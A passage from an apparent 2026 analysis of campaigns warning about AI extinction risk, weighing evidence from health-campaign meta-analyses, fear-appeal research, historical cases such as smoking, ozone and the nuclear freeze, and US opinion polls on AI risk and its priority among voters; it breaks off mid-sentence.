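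Moussaïd and colleagues recommend communicating the evidence openly. According to Innovations Report's *Risk Perception*, Gaissmaier wants this done without scaremongering or giving people "a false sense of security". This is sensible advice, but the team's experiment didn't test it. The participants had started with a balanced set of articles, so the results suggest that openness at the beginning isn't enough.

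Copying a message preserves it better than retelling it. Vaughan points out that people who forward an email pass on every word, unlike people who whisper a sentence along a line. A repost works like a forwarded email. A campaign can therefore put the condition, the definition and the request in the part that people will copy, rather than in a later interview or the sixth post in a thread. Coxon, for example, could have put the seven words "Right now there's no risk of extinction" next to his warning.

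## What earlier campaigns on other dangers achieved, and how fast

People may hear a warning correctly and still not change what they do. Researchers have measured this far more often for smoking, seat belts and vaccines than for AI. The dates of older campaigns are also known, so researchers can count the years between a public warning and a law.

### What an average health campaign changes

Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues pooled results from 48 American campaigns, with 168,362 respondents, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns on Behavior*. They expressed each campaign's effect as a correlation, *r*, between exposure to the campaign and the behaviour it recommended, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Seat belt campaigns had the largest effect, at 0.15, compared with 0.05 for campaigns against smoking and 0.04 for those promoting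 cancer screening.

If about half of people already do something, *r* × 100 is roughly the number of extra people per hundred who do it because of the campaign. Snyder and Hamilton (2000), in *U.S. health campaign effectiveness*, interpret their average *r* of 0.09 this way, as about 9 percent more people adopting the behavior. By the same reading, a seat belt campaign would persuade 15 people in a hundred and a smoking campaign five.

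For rarer actions the same correlation means fewer people:

extra people per hundred ≈ 200 × *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of people who take the action, averaged over those who saw the campaign and those who didn't. If 2 percent of people write to a politician about AI, an *r* of 0.05 means that the campaign leads about 1.4 more people per hundred to write, a rise from 1.3 to 2.7. Politicians would get about twice as many letters, though about 97 in a hundred people who saw the campaign still wouldn't write.

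Seat belt campaigns probably did so well because police enforced the law. Snyder and colleagues found that campaigns with an enforcement component worked better than those without. *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour* (Wakefield, Loken and Hornik, 2010) describes North Carolina's Click It or Ticket programme, during which seat belt use rose from 63 to 80 percent. Drivers had heard for years that belts save lives, but now they also expected a fine for not wearing one. Voters can't be fined for ignoring superintelligence, so the effect size of 0.05 for smoking campaigns is a more realistic guide for AI campaigns than the 0.15 for seat belts.

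Wakefield and colleagues reviewed campaigns on about twenty health topics and found strong evidence of benefit for only two, tobacco and road safety. The evidence can be strong even when the benefit is small, as the smoking figure shows. A later British summary, NIHR's *Mixed evidence shows some impact of mass media campaigns promoting tobacco control*, is no more favourable.

Campaigns do better when they ask people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, than when they ask for a new habit. The Community Guide's *New Publications Show Health Communication Works* reports that campaigns change behaviour when organisers also give out free or discounted products, such as bicycle helmets or condoms. The nearest equivalent for AI is a form that finds your representative and drafts an email to them.

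Some of the quickest changes came when parents learned of a danger they could easily avoid. In the United States, children's use of aspirin and cases of Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, both fell abruptly as the news reported a link between them, without any organised campaign. Parents could buy a different medicine, but someone who learns about the risk from superintelligence has no similarly easy way to avoid it.

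Well-funded campaigns can fail. Between 1998 and 2004 the US Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a campaign to keep young people off marijuana. According to Wakefield and colleagues, a national assessment found no benefit to young people's attitudes or behaviour, and some evidence that heavier exposure would make them more likely to intend to use the drug. The advertisements may have made teenagers think everybody was smoking it. Campaigners who stress that every company and country is racing to build superintelligence could conceivably make the race look normal in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

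Wakefield and colleagues found that benefits tended to fade once campaigns stopped. Snyder and Hamilton found larger effects in campaigns that lasted a year or less than in longer ones. This is encouraging when time is short, although the shorter campaigns may have had easier goals.

These figures mostly describe people changing their own behaviour. An AI campaign needs what Wakefield and colleagues call an indirect route, in which publicity leads to public discussion and then to a change in policy. Their example is an advertisement about second-hand smoke that persuades no smoker to quit but wins support for smoke-free laws. Such a law can outlast the campaign, so it matters less if viewers forget the advertisement.

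There is little evidence on whether campaigns work indirectly, by influencing policy. *Using media to impact health policy-making*, a systematic review, found only ten evaluation studies that met its criteria. One study examined a 2007 Pakistani television talk show that tried to get health officials to make commitments on camera about care for mothers and newborns. Researchers assessed the show by interviewing 20 of the 31 participants. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes a stronger case, citing research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a policy outcome since 1945. But without the number of groups that tried and failed, that figure doesn't show how often such efforts succeed.

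### Fear and a remedy that works

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants, mostly from studies about health. On average, more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards their advice by 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none.

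If 50 out of 100 people in the comparison group accept the advice and views follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 would raise that number to 61. The table converts some of the other averages in the same way.

| Kind of fear appeal | Effect in standard deviations | People per hundred who accept the advice, up from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Says that people can act or that acting will help | 0.43 | 67 |
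| Says neither | 0.21 | 58 |
| Asks for a one-off action | 0.43 | 67 |
| Asks for a repeated action | 0.21 | 58 |
| Tested on university students | 0.34 | 63 |
| Tested on the general population | 0.14 | 56 |

The gap between students and the general public could be due to chance, but campaigners should probably plan on the lower number, since most of their audience isn't at university.

Making a moderately frightening warning more frightening doesn't seem to help. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference between moderate and high levels of fear, though they had only 21 samples to examine. Messages that stressed only how bad the outcome would be improved attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour. Extinction is already as bad as outcomes get, so a campaign has more to gain by explaining why it could happen to the person watching than by describing it more vividly.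 Messages that mentioned death still persuaded people on average, which doesn't fit well with the claim that people avoid thoughts of death.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals worked better if they said that the recommended action would reduce the danger. Assuring people that they could take the action made no detectable difference.

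That is uncomfortable for AI campaigners, who have put a lot of work into making it easy to send an email. The harder question for a viewer is whether the email, or even the law it asks for, would prevent anything. A campaign could spend thirty seconds on why governments are able to stop the race, for instance because a few factories make the necessary chips. It can't honestly promise success, though. Even ControlAI thinks its campaign for a ban is more likely to fail than succeed, which is hard to present as a remedy that works. (Messages that cast doubt on their own remedy did not do detectably worse in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, so admitting the odds may cost less than one would expect.)

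Researchers disagree somewhat about whether fear appeals can do harm. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) reported that frightening messages can also lead people to avoid the subject or resist the advice. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages backfired on average, even when they offered no remedy. Their conclusion rests on far more studies, but I trust it more for vaccines than for a danger that no individual can remove.

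Researchers measure behaviour less often than other outcomes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and reports that fear generally improved attitudes, intentions and willingness to tell others. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

### Smoking after 1964

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Scientists had published strong evidence as early as 1950, but the report carried unusual authority because the committee that wrote it was unanimous and the tobacco industry had been allowed to veto its members.

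Congress responded in 18 months. The law it passed in July 1965 required a mild warning on cigarette packets but barred regulators for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements. The industry could accept this compromise, which is very close to the half-measure that ControlAI fears.

Anti-smoking advertisements reached television in 1967, after regulators told broadcasters that ran cigarette advertisements to give airtime to the case against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell. When a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect in January 1971, most of the free airtime for anti-smoking advertisements ended too, and consumption rose again for a while.

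Americans' beliefs about smoking changed faster than their smoking habits. The share who told Gallup that smoking causes cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968. About 42 percent of adults smoked in 1965, and that figure didn't fall to 25 percent until around 1990. Addiction and advertising each explain much of the delay.

AI campaigners should be able to work faster than anti-smoking campaigners did, because they don't need millions of people to break a habit. But by 1964 most families knew a smoker who had died, and experts had reached a conclusion that even a committee acceptable to the tobacco industry could sign. AI researchers are far from that kind of agreement. A campaign can't create it, though it can shorten the time the public takes to accept what experts agree on.

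### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed the damage, and the CFC industry attacked the warning for being a prediction from theory.

Of the four cases, ozone gives AI campaigners the most reason for hope, because governments restricted a profitable product partly on the basis of a forecast. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays within a few years, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

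The public mattered most at the start, when people were asked to make an easy change. Shoppers could switch to a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant and lose nothing. Refrigeration was harder to change, and progress slowed for years after the aerosol ban. Scientists, diplomats and environmental officials did most of the work on the treaty, helped by the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The Montreal Protocol was hardly a victory for mass education, though the officials might have had less room to act if nobody had heard of the ozone layer.

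Few firms made CFCs, just as few firms build the most capable AI systems. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs were only a small part of its business and it could expect to sell the replacements. It began to support international limits in 1986. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable other business, and a ban on superintelligence would prohibit the product they exist to build.

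The treaty could also start with a partial cut. Its first version called for CFC production to fall by half over about a decade, which was useful because every tonne not released prevented some harm. But halving the number of companies trying to build superintelligence wouldn't obviously halve the risk.

### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. It began with a manifesto by the arms researcher Randall Forsberg in 1980. In June 1982 around a million people marched in New York, and that November voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze referendum approved it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one later that year.

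The nuclear freeze campaign could hardly have done much better at public education in three years. Polls typically found that about 70 percent of Americans favoured a freeze. But in November 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, carried 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Voters evidently agreed with the campaign but cared more about other issues.

About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, when it aired on 20 November 1983. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists it among films that successfully raised an issue's salience, but gives no survey figures. But William Adams and colleagues, in *Before and After "The Day After"* (1986), compared surveys from just before and just after the broadcast and found very little change in opinion on nuclear policy. By then, people had been arguing about nuclear war for three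 years and publicity for the film had run for weeks, so many viewers may have learned nothing new from it. The model Coppock uses for survey experiments would predict a small effect in that case.

*The Day After* seems to have affected Ronald Reagan, who saw the film in October 1983, before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Four years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. Nobody can say how much the film contributed. Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons, a NATO exercise that autumn had alarmed Moscow, and the treaty would have been very unlikely without Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

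If the film helped, it did so by reaching elites rather than through its 100 million viewers. The freeze movement more plausibly influenced policy through the public, because it gave Reagan a political reason to talk to the Soviets, although it didn't achieve a freeze.

Campaigns against nuclear weapons resemble AI campaigns in some ways, since both ask rival powers to stop an arms race that could kill everyone. Nuclear campaigners had the advantage that everyone agreed the weapons worked. But they faced governments that owned the weapons, whereas AI campaigners mainly face companies, which governments can regulate.

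### *An Inconvenient Truth*

Al Gore's documentary about climate change opened in May 2006 and took about $24 million in American cinemas, roughly 19 times as much as *The AI Doc*. *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), by the economist Grant Jacobsen, is an unusually good test of whether the film led people to act. It compares purchases of carbon offsets in areas near a cinema showing the film with purchases in areas farther away. Carbon offsets are voluntary payments meant to cancel out a person's own emissions.

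In the two months after the release, offset purchases rose by about 50 percent more in postal areas within ten miles of a showing than elsewhere. The two kinds of area had followed similar patterns at other times, so the film probably caused the difference. But Jacobsen found little evidence that the people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

Buying an offset is much better evidence than a survey answer. But very few people bought offsets to begin with, so a 50 percent rise could mean a handful of extra purchases in each area. Offsets also suited a film like this one because viewers who were moved by it could buy them the same evening. If an AI campaign's viewers lost interest as quickly, it would need to ask them to write or call that same night, preferably while a bill is before the legislature.

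The political record is mixed. California passed a major climate law four months after the film opened, but legislators had introduced the bill in 2004. A national bill to cap emissions passed the House in 2009 but never passed the Senate. The first very large federal climate law came in August 2022, 16 years after the film, and relied mainly on subsidies. Climate campaigners were asking almost every industry to change, a much bigger problem than AI campaigners face. But they also had far more agreement among experts, and they still did not win a federal law of that size quickly.

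### People who share a warning and people who act on it

Climate researchers have directly tested whether messages that people share also get them to act. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024) reports the 63-country experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a comparison group. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a post, and effort on a tedious number-checking task, with real trees planted for people who kept at it.

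The gloomy message raised sharing by about 12 percentage points, while the largest gains in belief and policy support were between 2 and 3 points. None of the 11 got people to put more effort into the task, and several reduced it.

Sharing takes a second and the tree task took minutes, so some difference is unsurprising. Still, a campaign that chose its message by counting shares would have picked the gloomy one and planted no extra trees. The tree task is an odd stand-in for political action, since someone left too glum to check numbers might well still write one angry email.

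Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support more than any other exercise. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested an easier version in which an AI wrote the letter as if from 2050. They randomly assigned American parents to read either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter, presented as coming from a stranger or from the parent's own child as an adult. Each version described one future in which society acts on climate change and one in which it doesn't.

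Parents who read the letters felt much more empathy for people living in 2050 than parents who read the report, but the two groups' support for a package of climate policies was almost identical. The letter readers were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, a difference that could be due to chance. A letter from a parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger.

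The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale when a stranger wrote and by 0.30 when the child did. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis and treat it cautiously. The result fits the research on fear appeals, though, because a reader who doubts the good outcome can happen has less reason to pay for it.

Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, of whom 659 were in the report group and only 515 and 480 were in the two letter groups. If the three groups started out equal in size, roughly 80 percent of parents given the report read both parts, against about 60 percent of those given a letter. The moving letters thus lost more readers than the dry report, and the groups may no longer have been comparable. Everyone received the same basic facts, so the trial shows that emotion added little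 to the information, but it did not measure the effect of the information itself.

For AI campaigners, both experiments argue against treating a tearful audience or a widely shared clip as progress towards a law.

### How long governments took

The table shows the time from each public warning to the first official response and then to a larger one. The two films may not have caused the responses that followed them.

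| Warning | First official response | Delay | Larger policy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's report, January 1964 | Law on packet warnings, July 1965 | 1.5 years | Broadcast advertising ban in force, January 1971 | 7 years |
| Paper on CFCs, June 1974 | US ban on most CFC sprays, 1978 | 4 years | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years |
| Call for a nuclear freeze, 1980 | Non-binding House resolution, May 1983 | 3 years | No freeze; INF Treaty, December 1987 | 7 to 8 years |
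| *The Day After*, November 1983 | None clearly due to the film | | INF Treaty, December 1987 | 4 years |
| *An Inconvenient Truth*, May 2006 | California climate law, September 2006 | 4 months | Large federal climate law, August 2022 | 16 years |

Excluding California, whose bill was already under way, the first responses took between one and a half and four years. That is fast enough to matter even if timelines are fairly short, but these responses were only a mild label, a ban on the easiest use of CFCs and a nonbinding resolution. The larger policies mostly took 7 to 16 years. If the chance of still being in time halves every three years, it falls to about 40 percent after four years, 20 percent after seven and 5 percent after 13.

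A ban on superintelligence belongs with the larger policies because it would be costly and would need at least one rival government to agree. These dates are discouraging for anyone who expects the decisive moment in 2027 or 2028.

These campaigns are also probably too optimistic a guide, because they are the ones people remember. A list of dangers that campaigners publicised for years without getting any law would be longer, and the delays on it would have no end date.

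The starting dates are debatable too. The first cigarette label took 15 years, counting from the research of 1950. For AI, the count could start in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, or in summer 2026, with the Hugging Face hacks. Counting from the statement, more than three years have already passed. Counting from the hacks, a bill to prohibit superintelligence reached the British Parliament within months. That is faster than anything in the table except California's law, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

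The Montreal Protocol also shows that the final stage can be quick. Serious negotiations began in December 1986 and ended nine months later. Diplomats already had a framework convention from 1985, companies had a rough idea of what would replace CFCs, and countries could track a chemical that came from a known set of factories. AI negotiators would also have a known set of factories, but not yet a framework convention or a rough idea of a substitute. With so few engineers working on verification, public concern could surge before there is a treaty that anyone could check.

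## What opinion polls show about belief and priority

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but only about 1% named technology as the country's most important problem. The nuclear freeze movement faced a similar gap in 1984, when most voters supported a freeze but re-elected a president who disagreed with it.

### Possibility, worry and priority

Pollsters ask people whether AI could cause human extinction, whether that worries them, and how much AI matters to them compared with issues such as prices or immigration. Suppose a nurse thinks the risk is moderate, is somewhat concerned, and plans to vote based on petrol prices. A newspaper could accurately count her among the majority who worry about extinction, or among the many who don't consider AI their top issue.

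In an online poll for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, the London research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk of AI destroying humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Politico added these up and said, in a line quoted by Common Dreams, that 63 percent of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That is a fair summary, but leaving out the moderate group would have given 37 percent.

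In a Quinnipiac University poll from around 1 October, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) also quotes Quinnipiac's comment that Americans worry much more about people using AI to do harm. People who mainly fear scammers using chatbots may want quite different laws from people who fear losing control of future AI systems.

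People who answer yes to the question about AI and extinction may still think of other dangers first. When YouGov asked 1,128 adults in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 percent chose nuclear war, more than chose any other cause.

### Why 53, 63 and 73 percent don't make a trend

In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53 percent of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. Compared with Politico's 63 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent, fear of extinction seems to have risen by 20 points in a year, with half of the rise in the last few weeks.

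But the three pollsters asked different questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would probably tell YouGov that it isn't likely, Public First that the risk is moderate, and Quinnipiac that they are concerned. The polls could therefore make a country look as if it had gone from reassured to worried when nobody had changed their mind.

Small changes in wording also matter. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent for the US to stay ahead of the rest of the world. About ten days later, Quinnipiac asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 81 percent chose safety while 14 percent chose innovation. Some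 people probably care about beating other countries but not about innovation for its own sake, which would explain the 8-point difference in support for safety better than a change of opinion in ten days.

Support for slowing down varies in the same way. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent called slowing AI development a good thing and 13 percent called it a bad thing. A few days earlier, the Politico/Public First poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing, and 48 percent chose the pause while 31 percent wanted to continue. A pause is a stronger measure than a slowdown, so naturally more people opposed it. Campaigners and lobbyists will each quote the level of opposition that suits their case.

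The answer format can also change the result. YouGov's *AI* (2026) let 1,099 people tick as many feelings about advances in AI as they liked from a list, and 47 percent ticked "concerned" and 54 percent "cautious". People who would say yes if asked directly whether they were concerned can easily pass over the word in a list.

YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* found that 41 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The figures probably come from YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which surveyed 2,177 people between 18 February and 1 March. Larger shares of both liberals and conservatives were worried when a different 2026 YouGov survey named AI, even though anyone worried about AI ending humanity should also be worried about "a technology" doing so.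 Naming AI may remind people of news about it, or people may have grown more worried between the surveys.

Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that most surveys on AI cover a single point in time and that comparable figures over many years are rare. Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample more than once.

### How big a change has to be

Reuters and Ipsos have asked the same question about AI's effect on society since March 2026. In September, 39 percent said the effect was negative, up from 36 percent in August. The rise could be due to chance, because each poll surveyed different people, although it came in the month of Jacob Coxon's resignation and looks like a public response to a warning.

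If both polls are random samples, the standard error of the change, which measures how much it would bounce around by chance, is

standard error = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people asked. If the August poll was as large as the September one, this gives

√(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

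Chance alone keeps the change within 1.96 standard errors 95 percent of the time, which here means within about 3.8 points. The observed change was three. If opinion hadn't moved at all, two such polls would still differ by three points or more about 12 percent of the time. (Rounding adds some doubt too, since 36 and 39 could stand for a change of anywhere from two to four points.)

The real margin is probably wider, because no pollster gets a perfectly random sample. Pollsters correct for this by giving extra weight to people from groups that answered too rarely, which makes the result noisier. The design effect measures this added noise. It was 1.68 for the Annenberg center's survey of February and March 2026, so the survey's 1,330 respondents gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 790. If the Reuters/Ipsos polls had the same design effect, the change would have to exceed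 about 4.9 points to fall outside the margin of error.

The Straits Times also notes that 39 percent was the highest share since March, but this is weak evidence of a rise. If Reuters and Ipsos polled monthly and opinion never changed, chance alone would make the latest of seven readings the highest one time in seven.

The best climate messages in the 63-country experiment moved belief by two or three points. If a national campaign on AI did equally well with every adult in the country, an ordinary monthly poll could easily miss the change. A pollster would need about 2,000 people in each wave for a three-point change to be statistically significant, and about 4,100 for an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. Weighting would increase both numbers.

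Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the people leading AI development represent respondents' interests. The share who said no rose from 37 percent in April 2025 to 47 percent in March 2026, while the share who said they didn't know enough to answer fell from 54 to 46 percent. If at least a thousand people answered each time, a ten-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Over the same period, the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent, which is closer to what chance could produce.

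Pew Research Center has asked for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Concern has grown over that time, and *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that the under-30s have also lost much of their excitement. The repeated questions from Pew and Quinnipiac make it fairly safe to say that Americans like AI less than they did, but they are much weaker evidence of what Americans think about extinction, which none of them mention. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has begun asking the same questions in repeated waves of about 1,300 people, weighted the same way each time, and a question about losing control of AI would fit well into a series like that.

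### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Gallup measures priority by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It offers no list of answers, so people have to think of AI themselves. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category that would include AI, "advancement of computers/technology", never got above 1 percent between March and September 2026. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living, and 10 percent immigration.

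In July, less than half a percent of respondents named technology as a problem. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) reports a telephone sample of 1,200 adults, so that share amounts to fewer than six people after weighting. The low figure is more striking because respondents could name more than one problem.

AI ranks higher as a priority when pollsters mention it. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. It ranked 11th of 16 issues, just ahead of environment and climate policy at 41 percent and far behind the economy at 84 percent. AI ranked ninth among voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 12th among those who preferred Republicans.

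The difference between 1 percent and 44 percent comes from the question format. Voters who call AI very important can say the same about every other issue on the list. The strength of the wording also matters. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that 50 percent of registered voters called the economy "extremely important" in October, compared with the 84 percent who told Pew it was "very important".

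A pollster can also keep an issue out of the ranking by leaving it off the list. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) reports an April survey that asked about 13 national problems but not AI. Pew's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a different survey, of 5,062 adults from 28 September to 4 October, in which half said they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. That share was slightly above the 48 percent who were very concerned about people being unable to find work, but well below the 74 percent for petrol and energy prices.

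The election didn't obviously change the order of voters' priorities. In the November exit poll, voters who picked their most important issue from a list put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%* reports that when Gallup polled people again on 4–19 November, 20 percent named the cost of living as the most important problem and 16 percent named the economy in general. The Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries had also found that AI was a low priority, so the pattern isn't new or limited to the United States.

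This seems to conflict with Rob Wiblin's view that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash in the midterms. Opposition to data centres could partly reconcile the two. Pew found that 61 percent of voters dislike it when political leaders support building data centres nearby, and 8 percent like it. A candidate could lose votes over a data centre even if few voters listed AI among their top concerns. But those voters would be objecting to something in their neighbourhood, and many may never have thought about superintelligence.

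Gallup's question also gives a rough idea of how far campaigners have to go. ControlAI thinks AI must become one of the ten most salient issues. In September, an issue named by 3 percent of people would have tied for ninth place, so AI, at 1 percent, would have needed about three times as many mentions. 80,000 Hours thinks a halt would require AI risk to be the top priority, or maybe the second or third, and third place in September took 11 percent. Tripling AI's share sounds feasible for a well-funded campaign, but multiplying it by 11 would take something much bigger.

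Events have shifted the public's priorities before. *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (GZERO Media, 2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans named terrorism as the top problem in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Over the same weeks, the share who mentioned any economic problem to Gallup fell from 39 to 20 percent, although the economy hadn't improved. By August 2026, fewer than 1 percent named terrorism. An issue can thus go from barely mentioned to top concern within a month, but it has to displace other issues and may later be displaced itself.

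Pollsters at The Argument expect something similar for AI, and one of them worries that it will take a crisis. A colleague pointed to abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that ending it was unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans. AI's low ranking today is therefore a poor guide to how voters would react to a disaster.

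Earlier in the year, few senior congressional staff thought AI would be a top issue for voters in the midterms. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent included AI or data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most, while 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living.

### Liberals have become more worried and conservatives haven't

Liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, when they were about as worried as conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026 among liberals, and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. If YouGov surveyed about 300 people in each group each time, chance could explain a change of up to roughly 8 points, or 10 with Annenberg's design effect.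 The rise among liberals is well beyond that, but the one-point fall among conservatives could be chance. Two polls three years apart don't show when liberals became more concerned.

How divided the country looks depends on the question. The table compares answers from 2026. The groups aren't identical across polls, because Pew sorted voters by which party's candidates they preferred, YouGov by ideology or party, and Public First by their 2024 vote.

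| Question | Source | Right | Left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes leaders who support local data centres | Pew Research Center | 44% | 75% | 31 |
| AI is very important to my vote | Pew Research Center | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | YouGov | 44% | 61% | 17 |
| Wants a pause | The Blaze | 44% | 58% | 14 |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | The Blaze | 61% | 72% | 11 |
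| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov | 37% | 46% | 9 |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | The Blaze | 17% | 17% | 0 |

People on the left and right differ least about whether AI could destroy humanity and most about how much the risk matters and what to do about it. Trump voters were nearly split on a pause, with 44 percent for it and 40 percent for continuing, while Harris voters favoured it by two to one. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, stresses how closely the two sides agree, which is true of whether AI could destroy humanity but not of a pause.

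Part of the partisan gap in the importance voters attach to AI has little to do with AI itself. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues in 2026, perhaps because their party was out of power and angry about it. In Pew's survey, Democratic voters gave higher ratings to 12 of the 16 issues. They rated the 15 issues other than AI about 12 points higher on average, so the 20-point gap on AI is only about 8 points wider than usual. Climate policy was much more partisan, at 66 percent among Democratic voters and 15 percent among Republican voters.

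Still, liberals changed between 2023 and 2026 in a way that conservatives did not. Better arguments seem an unlikely cause, since Democrats and Republicans changed their views by similar amounts when Coppock and colleagues gave them opinion articles to read. Liberals may have seen more of the warnings, though, which would weaken this point. People also take cues from their own side's leaders. President Trump favours fast AI development, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, so a voter who trusts only one of them can adopt his view without weighing the arguments.

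Views on AI have not yet settled along party lines. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon has joined Sanders in calling for federal action, and in July 51 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Concern about the environment shows how the issue could become more partisan. Common Dreams reports an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, compared with about four in ten Republicans. A campaign that focuses on data centres will find a large and angry audience, but a more partisan one than a campaign about extinction would.

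### Why campaigners can't claim the credit

Even if the September rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real, a national poll can't separate its possible causes, because they all reached the country at the same time. Between the two polls, Coxon resigned, his former colleague Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate of the danger, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace. In the September poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news about the companies' calls. People were also still learning about the summer's hacks, arguing over data centres and using AI at work, while campaigners bought advertisements and posted videos throughout.

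Opinion can move a long way without any campaign, so a shift in the polls doesn't by itself show that a campaign worked. Surveys taken before and after a video have the same problem when there is no comparison group. In January, 43 percent of Americans told Pew they were very concerned about petrol and energy prices. By October, after the conflict with Iran had begun, 74 percent did.

News and campaigns also overlap. People from AI safety groups helped to spread Coxon's thread, and a reporter who had read their material might have written a better story about it. Campaigners could reasonably claim a share of the effect, but nobody can say whether it is a tenth or a half.

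The Future of Life Institute advertised in five states, so it would help to compare the change in those states with the change elsewhere over the same months. The table illustrates this comparison with invented numbers.

| Share who call AI a top concern | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with advertisements | 40% | 47% | +7 |
| Other states | 41% | 46% | +5 |

National news reached both groups of states, so the five-point rise in the states without advertisements is the best guess at what would have happened in the other states without the campaign. The remaining two points are the campaign's estimated effect. This estimate assumes that opinion in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is why it would be better to choose the states at random.

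Sampling error is the bigger obstacle. Each of the four percentages has its own error, and with 1,000 people behind each one the margin on the final answer is

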